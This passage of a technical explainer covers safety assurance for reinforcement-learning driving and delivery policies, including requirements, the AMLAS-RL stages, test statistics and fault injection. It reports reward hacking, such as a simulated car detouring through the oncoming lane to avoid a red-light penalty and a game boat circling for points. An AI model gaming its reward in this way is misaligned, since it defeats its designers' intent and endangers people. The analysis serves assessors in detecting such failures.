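| Failed main computer | Any | None, because the policy no longer runs | Any time spent waiting for the policy |

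The 2.7 seconds follow from the stopping distance. If v is the car's speed, τ the total delay before full braking, b the deceleration with healthy brakes, h the share of braking that remains and d the clear distance ahead, the car can stop in time only if

vτ + v² / (2hb) ≤ d

At 110 km/h the car travels 30.6 metres a second. With weak brakes it needs 117 metres to stop, which leaves 83 of the 200 metres, or about 2.7 seconds, for delays. With healthy brakes it could wait 4.6 seconds before braking. If the policy waited that long with weak brakes, the car would hit the queue at about 78 km/h.

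The 2.7 seconds has to cover every stage of the car's response. Its designers might allow 0.5 seconds for perception to detect the queue, 1.2 for the fault estimator, 0.2 for the policy and 0.5 for brake pressure to build, with 0.3 in reserve. The policy's requirement could then be: "For any braking share from 0.5 to 1, the policy shall keep the car able to stop within the clear distance ahead. It shall respond to a new fault estimate within 0.2 seconds. If another vehicle cuts in and makes stopping impossible, it shall brake fully unless a clear lane is available."

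The other components need requirements too. If the estimator reports a braking share of 0.6 when the true share is 0.5, the calculated stopping distance is 19 metres too short, so the estimator needs a limit on overestimates as well as a deadline. It needs data from recent braking to meet that deadline, so someone has to decide how often the car should test its brakes. No requirement on the policy can help when the main computer fails, so the requirement for that case must apply to an independent fallback with its own computer and power supply.

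### Why the requirements concern sequences

Engineers can set acceptable rates of misses and false alarms for a network that detects pedestrians in images, then check each output against a label. In RL, most single actions have no such label. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people writing the requirements usually don't know which action is right in each state, because the policy is meant to learn that. The paper concludes that requirements should cover the sequence of steps.

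A requirement that applies to one command at a time can fail to rule out a hazard created by several commands together. During a lane change, a policy might start to steer a slow car towards the shoulder, turn back because a van is approaching, and start again when the van slows. Each decision could be reasonable given the traffic at that moment, but together they could leave the car straddling two lanes for ten seconds. That would violate the requirement "once the car has crossed the lane marking, it shall complete or abandon the change within four seconds".

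The outcome of a sequence of decisions depends on more than the policy. If a car stops too late, the cause may be the policy, the estimator, worn tyres or a driver who cut in. So requirements on an RL policy overlap with requirements on the whole vehicle, and Imrie and colleagues note that the overlap grows as the policy controls more of the vehicle. It is almost complete for a policy that drives the car and smaller for one that only steers. An assessor should therefore be wary of evidence that covers only the network.

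Requirements on sequences also need a stated distribution of initial states. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, write that the natural measure for an image classifier is the probability of an error per random image, while for an RL controller it is the probability of a crash per random initial state. The second measure is defined only once someone specifies how often each initial state occurs, a distribution they call the operational profile. For example, if the initial states include a brake fault on an empty road at 30 km/h and the same fault behind a queue at 110 km/h, a developer could improve the crash rate just by including more of the first.

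### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, guides developers through building an assurance case for a component that learns from labelled examples. In July 2025 Imrie and colleagues, also at York, adapted it for RL as AMLAS-RL. Each stage produces documents, evidence and the part of the safety argument that uses them.

| Stage | Main outputs | What differs from supervised learning |
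|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements allocated to the learned component | Nothing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements in a form that RL engineers can use | They describe behaviour over many steps, and engineers flag any that conflict with the task |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements with a justification, a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan | Plans take the place of fixed datasets |
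| 4. Model learning | The trained policy, a development log and internal test results | The log includes the reward function and any separate cost function |
| 5. Verification | Verification results and a log | Tests target dangerous situations and possible reward hacking |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | The log has to cover sequences of states |

The third stage changes most. In supervised learning, the developer can collect and inspect the data before training, but an RL policy generates its own data by acting, so the simulator and the training procedure determine what it experiences. AMLAS-RL keeps the four properties that AMLAS requires of data and applies them to the simulator and the training plan. For the motorway car, relevance would mean that the simulated sensors match the real ones. Accuracy would mean that half-strength brakes slow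 the simulated car as they would a real one. Completeness would mean that the simulator includes every fault on the hazard list. Balance would mean that rare combinations, such as a brake fault in heavy traffic, come up often enough in training.

A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it while they build the policy. This separation matters particularly for RL because a developer who knows the test scenarios can train on them, and a high score would be weak evidence of how the policy performs in other scenarios. If the policy fails at any stage, work returns to an earlier stage. A failure in verification may expose a gap in the training plan or a requirement that no policy could meet.

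### A delivery vehicle with three requirements

Imrie and colleagues apply the stages to a small simulated delivery vehicle, which steers by turning its left and right wheels at different speeds. It must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones, which might, for example, expose its cargo to radiation. The positions are random. Three rings of 16 range sensors detect the goal, the zones and the obstacle. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per timestep.

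The first stage produces three requirements:

- SR1: the vehicle reaches the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions.
- SR2: it spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones. A hazard study found that about 20 or more in total could put the cargo at substantial risk.
- SR3: it hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. People have to retrieve a damaged vehicle, which puts them at risk.

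The policy controls the whole vehicle, so the second stage adopts these requirements unchanged. It also includes a warning to the engineers that SR2 and SR3 can conflict with the task, since the quickest route may run through a zone or close to the obstacle. The developers trained the policy for an initial 500 episodes in the Safety-Gymnasium simulator and tested it in 1,000 random missions. The verification team ran 500 more random missions, then 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team also used model checking, which calculates probabilities from a simplified mathematical model, here based on 5,000 further trials.

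| Measure | Requirement | Developers' test | General verification | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues judge that the policy generally meets its requirements but fails SR1 and SR2 near the obstacle, and they recommend returning to the third stage. The policy would have passed the developers' own test. A second team found the failure because it chose a difficult starting position, which is a good argument for the method.

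### What the vehicle's test results establish

The general test does not establish that the policy meets SR1. The policy succeeded in 304 of 500 missions (60.8%), with a 95% confidence interval of about 56.5% to 65.1%. Adding the developers' 1,000 missions narrows the interval to between 57.9% and 62.9%, which still includes rates below the target. Many more trials would be needed to show that a policy this close to its target meets it.

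The shortfall near the obstacle is also uncertain. The vehicle succeeded in 144 of those 250 missions (57.6%), with an interval from about 51% to 64%. Even a true rate of 57.6% might not break SR1, because SR1 does not specify where missions start. If SR1 covers a mixture of starting positions, and the two test results hold exactly, the combined rate falls below 60% only when more than a quarter of missions start near the obstacle. If SR1 applies separately to each type of start, a low success rate for even a rare type can break it. Stating the operational profile in the requirement would have settled this before the tests.

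SR2 has a more serious problem, because the hazard study concerned the total time in unsafe zones during a mission, whereas the test results are averages over missions. The average of 15.51 doesn't show that any particular mission stayed within the 20-timestep limit, since nearly three quarters of missions could have spent 21 timesteps in the zones if the rest avoided them entirely. The average near the obstacle, 23.48, shows that at least some missions exceeded the limit. A testable version would be "in at least 99% of missions, the vehicle shall spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones", with the percentage based on how much harm the cargo can tolerate. The developer would then report how many missions exceeded the limit.

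Another risk is that measurement stops when the mission ends, even if the danger continues. In the general test, 60.8% of missions reached the goal and 5.4% ended in a collision, so about a third apparently ran out of energy. Successful missions in the developers' test finished with an average of 161 units left, so they took about 89 timesteps. Many of the vehicles that ran out of energy were probably stuck or circling, since they had almost three times as long. If a vehicle runs out of energy inside an unsafe zone, the mission ends and the count stops, but the cargo stays there. The same problem arises when the motorway car stops in a live lane. An assessor should make sure that measurement continues until the danger has passed.

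The evidence for SR3 is stronger in the general test, where the interval for the collision rate runs from about 3.4% to 7.4%. Near the obstacle, the interval extends to about 11%, just past the limit. The developers' figure of 7.56% also needs explaining, because 1,000 missions cannot contain 75.6 collisions.

Some of the paper's formulas contradict its text. The variable m equals 2 after a collision and 3 at the goal, yet the printed checks are

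P[m = 2] ≥ 0.6 and P[m = 3] ≤ 0.1

Taken literally, these requirements are met only if the vehicle crashes in at least 60% of missions and reaches the goal in at most 10%. The printed reward is progress towards the goal minus a cost, and the cost of a collision is −10, so each crash adds 10 points to the reward.

The results suggest that these are printing errors. With a collision rate of 5.8%, the first check would have failed as printed, and a policy that earned 10 points for each crash would probably have crashed far more often. However, the assurance case depends on the code that ran, so an assessor should check the labels and the sign in the public repository that Imrie and colleagues link to before accepting or rejecting the results. With a real vehicle, a reversed sign in a reward would be a safety defect, so the development log should include the reward as code and a test that a collision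 lowers it.

### If a wheel motor can fail

None of the three requirements mentions a fault. Suppose either wheel motor can weaken or stop. In the health vector from the robot experiments, h = (0.5, 1) means the left wheel reaches only half the speed the policy commands. To drive straight, the policy has to slow the right wheel to match, so the vehicle can reach only half its normal top speed.

An average successful mission at full speed would then take about 178 timesteps instead of 89, still within the 250 units of energy. But if the vehicle kept to the same routes, its time in unsafe zones would also double, from about 15.5 timesteps to 31, so it could deliver its goods on time but ruined. To meet SR2, the policy needs to learn different routes for a weak motor, or to give up missions it could finish.

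If the left motor stops altogether and its wheel stays still, the vehicle can only swing in a circle around that wheel. It might clear the edge of a zone this way, but it cannot drive to a distant goal. Keeping a 60% success target for this fault would make no sense. The vehicle instead needs a fallback requirement that says where and how soon it must stop. The additions might look like this, with limits chosen only for illustration:

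| Added requirement | Component responsible |
|---|---|
| FR1: The policy receives measured wheel speeds and its own recent commands. | Sensors and policy inputs |
| FR2: With either motor at 50% to 99% of its speed, the vehicle reaches the goal or stops outside every unsafe zone in at least 95% of missions. | Policy |
| FR3: With a dead motor, the vehicle stops before it can reach the obstacle, in at least 99% of cases where stopping is physically possible. | Fault detector and policy |
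| FR4: If the vehicle stops in an unsafe zone, the time limit keeps running until someone removes the vehicle or its cargo. | Recovery service |
| FR5: FR2 and FR3 hold separately for the left and right motors, and for faults that begin at any point in a mission. | Whole vehicle |

FR1 is necessary because the policy in the example receives only the 48 current range readings and its networks have no memory, so it cannot recognise a dead motor.

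FR3 depends on delay. A vehicle that starts 0.2 metres from the obstacle, and counts as having hit it at 0.1 metres, can move only 0.1 metres closer. The combined delay of the fault detector, the policy and the motors must be shorter than the time the vehicle takes to cover that distance.

FR5 prevents good results on common missions from hiding bad results after rare faults. If a motor fails in one mission in 1,000 and the vehicle then always hits the obstacle, the overall collision rate rises only from 5.4% to about 5.5%, which still meets SR3. Faults are much rarer in cars, so a good average over all driving gives almost no information about the fallback policy.

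These additions affect every stage. The first stage has to allocate FR4 to people outside the vehicle, the third needs a simulator that models faulty motors, and the fifth needs tests in which a motor fails near the obstacle and inside a zone.

### Other published assurance arguments

AMLAS-RL assumes that training ends before deployment. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, consider a system that keeps learning after deployment. Their argument rests on four claims: the system is in a safe configuration, it can change safely to another configuration, it can safely enter a fail-safe state if it cannot make such a change, and the fail-safe state is itself safe. Together, these claims should guarantee at least a minimum level of safety, possibly with reduced functionality.

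Although Bragg and Habli were concerned with learning, their four claims also suit a frozen policy that has to handle a fault. For the motorway car, the claims would cover normal driving, driving on at 78 km/h with weak brakes, the fallback manoeuvre and the minimal risk condition. The fourth claim needs particular care because a minimal risk condition may be a stop in a live lane. Bragg and Habli also warn that excessive constraints can make a system less safe. For example, a ban on lane changes with weak brakes would keep the car from reaching the shoulder. They leave the evidence for the claims to later work. A developer can produce some of it with AMLAS-RL by working through its stages separately for normal driving, degraded driving and fallback.

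Their most ambitious idea, which they call "highly contentious", is a system that updates its own safety case as it learns. The system would then produce both the behaviour and the case for trusting it, a problem that a frozen policy avoids.

An assessor can test any of these arguments by looking for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. The templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Dstl, the UK's defence research laboratory, include generic defeaters alongside arguments about hazards, monitors and learned components. Some defeaters are specific to RL. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) consider a claim that a system can recognise unfamiliar situations because several separately trained policies disagree there.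 But the policies may also disagree because two actions are equally good, such as stopping on the shoulder or taking an exit just ahead. Eilers and colleagues propose a way to tell these cases apart and test it in a simple grid world. They add that a vehicle's detector would have to recognise the novelty that matters for risk early enough for the vehicle to reach a safe state.

Sivakumar's thesis presents a safety case for the Quanser QCar, a scale-model car for teaching and research that other researchers had already trained by RL to cross a junction without traffic lights. Sivakumar's hazard analysis produced two safety goals: to prevent collisions with other vehicles and to prevent unintended acceleration. Sivakumar then applied the first, second and sixth stages of AMLAS, omitting the data, training and verification stages because the policy was already complete.

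An assessor would look to those three stages for gaps in the training and for evidence from independent tests. A finished policy can still be verified, so having one is a weak reason to omit the verification stage. The evidence for the performance requirements comes instead from the earlier researchers' hardware results, which show four traffic scenarios without a collision. If each scenario ran once, four successes out of four are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 47%, compared with the required 96%.

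Even 96% looks weak for a goal of preventing collisions. A car that met it exactly and crossed ten such junctions a day would crash about every two and a half days. Sivakumar does not derive the figure from a tolerable rate of harm. Another requirement is that the car must not cross first if its driving policy is less aggressive than those of the other cars, but Sivakumar also notes that the car does not know how the others will behave. No requirement directly addresses unintended acceleration, although preventing it is one of the two safety goals.

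The thesis is still useful because it publishes the full chain from hazards to evidence, which companies rarely do, so outsiders can find these problems. But the chain does not include a component fault, because the car operates indoors with working sensors and motors. A developer of a fallback policy could reuse the argument's structure but would have to supply the fault analysis, the requirements for degraded driving and all the evidence that the policy meets them.

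## Designing the reward and the training, and recognising when they have failed

A policy learns from its reward and from what happens in the simulator, so a safety requirement shapes its behaviour only if the developers have built it into one or the other. In an August 2026 study, researchers watched recordings of their policies' failures and sorted them by cause, showing many of the ways this can go wrong.

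In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained driving policies for the Estonian city of Tartu, where they hope to put one on a real car. They used self-play, in which one policy controls every moving vehicle in the simulator and so learns to drive among copies of itself. The approach came from Apple's Gigaflow system. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gigaflow beat specialised policies on three public benchmarks without learning from human driving.

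On the CARLA Leaderboard test routes, Gigaflow scored 93 out of 100 and the two Tartu policies scored 30 and 29. The score is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. The Tartu policy with a transformer network completed 84% of each route on average, so it lost most of its points through infractions.

The reward is only one possible cause of the gap. The Tartu networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and trained on 57 and 630 years of simulated driving, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. Gigaflow also trained on altered versions of CARLA's maps, which the Tartu policies had not trained on.

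### What the reward left out

The Tartu reward gives 0.25 points for each waypoint and deducts points for collisions, leaving the road, crossing a red light and harsh acceleration. Smaller terms encourage the car to keep moving and stay in its lane. It has no term for stop signs, because the Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same object and yield signs are much more common there.

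CARLA requires a full stop at stop signs. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The policy had learned to stop when stopping avoided a collision, which is often when a stop sign matters most, so the omission is hard to notice in ordinary tests. The reward also has no term for giving way to pedestrians. With a person waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the person walked across on a fixed path, the car drove over the crosswalk in front of them in 15%.

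Sisask and colleagues also used an easy test that an assessor could borrow. They hid the stop lines from the policy and reran 63 junction scenes. Who gave way changed in only one scene, so the policy was apparently making no use of the lines. The same test would work on the motorway car. An assessor could change only the estimate of braking force that the policy receives and see whether the car brakes earlier. If it doesn't, the estimate has no influence on braking, however accurate it is.

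The obvious remedy is to add another reward term. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer self-play system whose simulator requires a car to stay below a set speed for a set time at each stop sign. Some requirements are harder to write as reward terms. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general rule for computing whether a vehicle has yielded, so they suggest learning that behaviour from human driving.

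New reward terms can also overcorrect. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car rewarded for every second it drove at any positive speed learned to avoid collisions, but it drove too conservatively until the researchers rewarded high speed instead.

A reward with few terms can be enough for a short task. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used only three, for reaching a goal, colliding and leaving the road. Their cars reached 99.8% of goals in unseen scenes, with collisions and off-road events together below 0.8%. However, each scene lasted nine seconds, and the simulator removed a car once it reached its goal. A fallback manoeuvre has more requirements than this task, so an assessor should ask for a table that links each requirement to a reward term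 or, where no term exists, to a test.

### Going round the red light

Reward hacking depends on a gap in a reward that looks complete. In the Tartu simulator, a traffic light is a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car loses points if it touches the line while the line is red. The line does not extend across the oncoming lane. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected, the car had used the oncoming lane to drive round the line.

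The published reward shows why this could earn a higher reward. With the penalty weights at their maximum, as they were in the tests, the penalty is 1 point for crossing the line and about 0.025 points per 0.1-second step, or 0.25 per second, for driving against the direction of a lane. A two-second detour therefore loses half as many points as crossing the line, and the car reaches its next waypoints sooner than if it had waited.

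The researchers attribute the other 84% to a difference in definitions. In those cases the car had already crossed the line when the light changed. CARLA also counts a violation if a car has passed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red. Most of these cases may be harmless, but the explanation looks incomplete. The researchers say Gigaflow used a very similar light and penalty, yet its red-light infraction rate was 0.01, against 2.20 for the Tartu transformer. If the definition were the whole cause, Gigaflow's rate should have been high too.

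Benchmarks differ more widely in how they treat running a red light. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, CARLA penalises it almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan does not count it. An assessor should take the definition of a violation from the traffic law where the car will drive and have the developer rescore the recordings against it.

Gigaflow's developers also had to deal with a subtler incentive to run red lights, which arises because discounting lowers the value of rewards delayed by waiting. Suppose the rest of the trip is worth 5 points and running the light carries a 1-point penalty. With Gigaflow's discount of 0.999 per 0.3-second step, a ten-second wait loses about 0.16 points, so waiting is better, but a two-minute wait loses about 1.65 points, which is more than the penalty for running the light. The developers kept red lights in training to ten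 seconds or less, and their policy still waited at longer ones in the benchmarks.

This works, but the reward is still flawed. The protection probably depends on the policy having no memory, so that it can detect a red light but not how long the light has been red. A policy that needs memory to detect a fault loses this protection, so its developer should test long waits separately.

For the detour, Sisask and colleagues propose a further penalty for driving through the junction on red. That would close this gap, but developers cannot show by patching that no others remain. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, a 2022 theoretical paper, compares the reward used in training with the one the designers care about. The pair is hackable if some change of policy raises the first and lowers the second. Over the set of all policies that can randomise their actions, every pair is hackable unless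 one reward is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists but not whether training will find it, so developers still have to search for hacks in the policies that training produces.

The first sign of reward hacking is usually that reward rises while some independent measure gets worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a drone that earns points for radio coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low. Software errors can look similar, so the book suggests checking whether a simple scripted policy can reproduce the behaviour, whether the observations are correct and whether the simulator executes the action that the policy chose. The last check needs care when the simulation includes a fault, because some faults, such as a weak brake, are supposed to change the executed action.

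Gigaflow's developers found that once crashes had become very rare, software errors caused most of the remaining ones. They watched videos of the incidents and traced some to gaps in the map, sometimes less than a millimetre wide, where a car was counted as having left the road. An assessor should ask to see such recordings, including some from the runs with the highest reward, since a reward hack could explain the high score.

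### How a fallback reward can go wrong

Suppose the developers of the motorway car want it to stop soon and safely. They deduct 100 points for a collision and 0.1 points for each second before the car stops, and end the simulation once it has stopped. With half its braking force, the car needs about eight seconds to stop in its lane. Reaching the shoulder might take 20 seconds, with a 1% risk of a collision on the way.

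| | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for time | 0.8 | 2 |
| Expected charge for a collision on the way | 0 | 1 |
| Total the policy learns from | 0.8 | 3 |
| Expected charge for a collision after stopping, if the simulation continued | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total until help arrives | 10.8 | 3.5 |

The last two rows assume a 10% chance that another vehicle hits the car if it stops in the lane and a 0.5% chance if it stops on the shoulder. These risks are illustrative, but the reversal occurs as long as the lane is much more dangerous than the shoulder. Training would teach the car to stop in traffic because the simulation ends while the stopped car can still be hit.

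Published systems have had a version of this problem. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier self-play simulators rewarded cars only for reaching a goal and removed them once they arrived. The cars accelerated unnaturally towards their goals and mostly stopped there when the simulator left them in place.

Charging for every second in a live lane creates a different trap. Let the charge be 0.2 points per step, with ten steps a second and a discount of 0.999. If a collision costs 100 points and ends the simulation, a car that expects to wait more than about 69 seconds for a gap scores better by crashing at once. In ordinary driving, a crash also forfeits the points for future waypoints. During a fallback there may be few points left to earn, and the crash stops the charges. The designer can prevent this by making the collision penalty larger than the most that endless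 charges could add up to:

collision penalty > c / (1 − γ)

where c is the charge per step. Here the limit is 0.2 / 0.001, or 200 points.

A developer may also pay the car for progress towards the shoulder, since a reward that arrives only at the end is hard to learn from. The best-known warning about such payments comes from a video game. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a boat in a race earned points for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets as they reappeared, scoring 20% more than human players on average without finishing. DeepMind (2020) explained that intermediate rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. This means giving each state a value Φ, for example one that rises as the car nears the shoulder, and paying

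γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for the step from s to s′. The car then pays back what it earned if it moves away again. Over a whole manoeuvre, the discounted payments cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, as long as the designer sets Φ to zero at the end. Weaving back and forth earns nothing. An assessor can check for this form in the code in minutes, although it does nothing to correct a mistake in the main reward.

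Reward terms that suit a car without faults can do harm after a fault. Of the four terms below, *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists the first two as in use, and the other two resemble terms in the Tartu and Gigaflow rewards.

| Term | What it may encourage after a fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for braking, for comfort | Braking late, when the stopping distance has doubled | When braking starts, with and without the charge |
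| Bonus for each moment without a collision | Waiting in a live lane, which earns points until something hits the car | Whether the bonus stops outside a safe stopping place |
| Bonus for moving above a minimum speed | Driving on when the car should end its trip | Whether the bonus ends once the fallback begins |
| Bonus for staying near the lane centre | Reluctance to cross onto the shoulder | Whether the shoulder counts as a permitted lane |

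### When every other driver gives way

Self-play can also teach a policy to rely on help that human drivers won't give. In the Tartu team's 63 junction scenes, two cars approached on a collision course, one on the main road and one behind a stop line. They never collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way to the one that should have waited. Because both cars ran the same policy, they could follow their own convention about who went first, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect to go first.

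The training records show how much a careful driver's safety depended on other drivers. Each simulated driver had a random weight on collisions between 0 and 1, and those with low weights had little incentive to avoid them. Pairs with at least one driver below 0.1 made up about 19% of all pairs but 49% of collisions late in training, so they were about four times as likely to collide as other pairs. The other driver's weight made little difference in these pairs.

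For the motorway car, the drivers behind matter most. If it slows to 78 km/h, traffic at 110 km/h closes on it at almost 9 metres a second. A copy of the policy driving the car behind receives the slowing car's exact speed and can react within a tenth of a second, but a person who looks away for two seconds loses 18 metres of the gap.

This dependence also affects how to read Gigaflow's most striking result. In dense simulated traffic, its cars travelled over 3 million km on average between incidents, whereas American drivers have a police-reported crash about every 829,000 km. Every driver in that test was the same policy on cautious settings, with a top speed of 72 km/h and no random disturbance to how the cars moved. The result therefore supports a claim only about cars without faults driving among cautious copies of the same policy.

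Gigaflow also did well among vehicles that it did not control. In 44,097 scenes on the Waymax benchmark, it had 187 collisions, and its developers judged only five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. Its training may have helped, because up to 5% of the simulated drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason. Wu and colleagues add traffic that follows conventional rules, along with crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians. Their policy scored 94.19 on a nuPlan benchmark where Gigaflow scored 93.8. Both scores come from simulation.

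Another remedy is to use human driving data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) penalised a self-play policy for departing from a model trained on 30 minutes of human driving. When the policy was tested among recorded human drivers, the penalty reduced the rate of at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%, but the rate of leaving the road rose from 0.6% to 1.4%, which offsets more than half of the gain if the two count equally. The recorded drivers also could not react to the car. After a fault, the penalty might do harm, because it would pull the policy towards braking at the distance people use in healthy cars.

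A policy can also give way too much. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that most remaining failures of a well-trained self-play policy were timeouts, in which the car kept yielding or got stuck. A motorway car that waits in a live lane for a perfect gap would fail in the same way. The paper's remedy is to return to an earlier moment, retry with a bolder or more cautious style, and train on the retry only if it succeeds twice without causing a new or earlier collision for anyone else. This fixed a substantial share of the timeouts.

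An assessor should ask for the same accounting of harm to other vehicles, and for results when other drivers are inattentive, insist on their right of way or follow too closely.

### From a 10% difference to a 50% fault

The vehicle may also respond differently from the one in training. Sisask and colleagues multiplied each simulated car's steering and acceleration commands by hidden random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a different simulator from the one used in training, because they steered too much or too little.

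These factors play the same role as the entries in the health vector h, and the motorway car's brake entry of 0.5 is five times as far from normal as anything the Tartu policies met in training. In the Tartu simulator, the strongest braking command is 4 metres per second squared:

| Share of braking force | Stopping distance from 50 km/h |
|---|---|
| 1 (healthy) | 24 m |
| 0.9 (the weakest in training) | 27 m |
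| 0.5 (the motorway car's fault) | 48 m |

The researchers also varied tyre grip, but this never weakened straight-line braking, because even the lowest grip allowed a deceleration of 6.9 metres per second squared. Gigaflow varied how quickly a car responded to throttle and steering commands, by factors from 0.8 to 1.25, but kept the car's braking limit at 5 metres per second squared. Neither system practised driving with seriously weak brakes, though neither project set out to train for that.

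They would not necessarily fail with weak brakes. The simulated jet stayed stable with ailerons 70% weaker than in training, but the drone policy trained only on a healthy aircraft crashed on every flight with a damaged wing. The Tartu result shows that a policy trained on one exact response can be useless on another vehicle, and that modest variation in training can fix this. It doesn't show how far beyond 10% the fix holds.

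Widening the range to include 0.5 would not be enough. The Tartu transformer receives only current observations and no estimate of how well its brakes work, so it could be safe only by always leaving 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If braking varied by 10%, allowing for the worst case would add 3 metres to the normal stopping distance.

Gigaflow and TerraZero give the policy the true values of the factors they vary. A developer who does the same will have only estimates of those values on the road, and should train the policy with realistic errors in them. The Tartu policies also assume perfect information, in their case about the detection of other vehicles. Sisask and colleagues say that training must include hidden objects and detection errors before a policy can work in practice.

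An assessor should ask for a list of every quantity that varied in training, with its range and whether the policy received it as an input. The assessor should then ask for test results at the edges of each range and beyond them. These results are evidence only to the extent that the simulated fault matches a real one, which simulator validation must check.

### One training run out of many

Sisask and colleagues trained each of their two networks once. The margin of ±1 on the score of 30 comes from driving every route three times with the same network, so it doesn't measure how much the score would vary between training runs. Chance in training can have a large effect. In the 2023 fallback study, identical settings led to a collision in 53 runs out of 100. The results from Sisask and colleagues also can't show which type of network is better, because the two were trained on very different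 amounts of driving.

A developer can discard bad training runs, but the tests used to choose the best policy can then overstate its safety. Suppose a developer trains 20 policies that each fail in 1% of situations, and tests each policy in 100 randomly chosen situations. Each policy has a 37% chance of passing every test, so at least one will almost certainly do so. If the developer chooses that policy and reports no failures in 100 tests, the result shows very little. Running a fresh set of tests once, after the choice, removes this bias.

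Variation between runs also affects each update a manufacturer makes by retraining on new data, so good results from the last release are only weak evidence that the new one will perform well. Fixing the random seed would let an assessor reproduce a particular policy, but it would not make a retrained policy reliable.

A developer would need 59 successes in a row to claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of runs succeed. Each Tartu run took eight to ten days on one graphics processor, so 59 would take about 530 processor-days. A car maker could afford that, but few academic groups could. The developer should at least report how many policies it trained, how many it rejected and why, since a policy selected from a mostly dangerous batch needs closer scrutiny.

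### Whether these failures would reach a real vehicle

There is a good case that they would not. Engineers write a vehicle's reward for training and can revise it, whereas game designers did not write their scores for that purpose. The Tartu team found the detour by watching recordings and proposed a plausible fix. Gigaflow had almost no red-light violations under a similar reward, so better training may remove some hacks even without such a fix. A production vehicle could also have filters that block bad actions the policy selects, and a frozen policy cannot learn a new hack on the road.

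A frozen policy keeps the hacks it learned in training, however. If it has learned to drive round a red light, it may do the same at any real junction that looks similar enough. The Tartu policies are also closer to a production system than a racing boat is, because the researchers built them for an eventual real car and wrote the reward themselves. Red lights are common, so the team could watch 110 violations, but serious brake faults are so rare in service that a fallback policy could carry a hack for years before anyone saw it.

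The second argument is stronger for fallback policies, because the first relies on people noticing the problem. However, it does not show how often hacks remain in finished vehicles. None of these self-play studies tested a policy on a real car, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about the physical world must wait for work on transferring policies from simulation. A useful first experiment would test a policy with a known hack, such as the Tartu detour, on a closed track with working traffic lights. Until someone does that, an assessor can use the simulated failures as a list of what to look for, but not to estimate how often they would occur on the road.

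## Testing the policy with injected faults

Fault injection lets developers test the fallback policy without waiting for faults to occur naturally. If a serious brake fault arises once in 100,000 hours of driving, a developer who waits will learn almost nothing about the policy before release. Testers instead weaken a simulated brake, falsify a sensor reading or limit the pressure in a real brake line, then record what the policy does. How much the results prove depends on which faults the testers choose, how many tests they run and how closely the simulator matches the car.

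### Choosing the faults

*Exploring Fault Parameter Space Using Reinforcement Learning-Based Fault Injection* (Moradi, Oakes and colleagues, 2020) describes a fault by its type, location and time. Tests of a driving policy also need to vary the fault's severity, the traffic around the car and the car's estimate of its own condition.

| Choice | Examples for the motorway car |
|---|---|
| Type and location | Weak brakes, one brake that stays on, a failed side radar, slow steering |
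| Severity | 90%, 70%, 50% or 30% of braking force left |
| Onset | While cruising, halfway through a lane change, during hard braking |
| Traffic | Empty road, queue ahead, lorry close behind, blocked shoulder |
| Diagnosis | Correct, late, too optimistic, false alarm |

Ten options in each row would give 100,000 combinations, so testers have to sample them. They need one sample that follows the frequencies expected on the road, to estimate how often the policy fails, and another that concentrates on difficult cases, to find out how it fails.

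Intermittent faults belong in both. Suppose a brake alternates between full and half force every half second. An estimator that averages over the last second would put the braking force at about 75%, when it is always either 50% or 100%.

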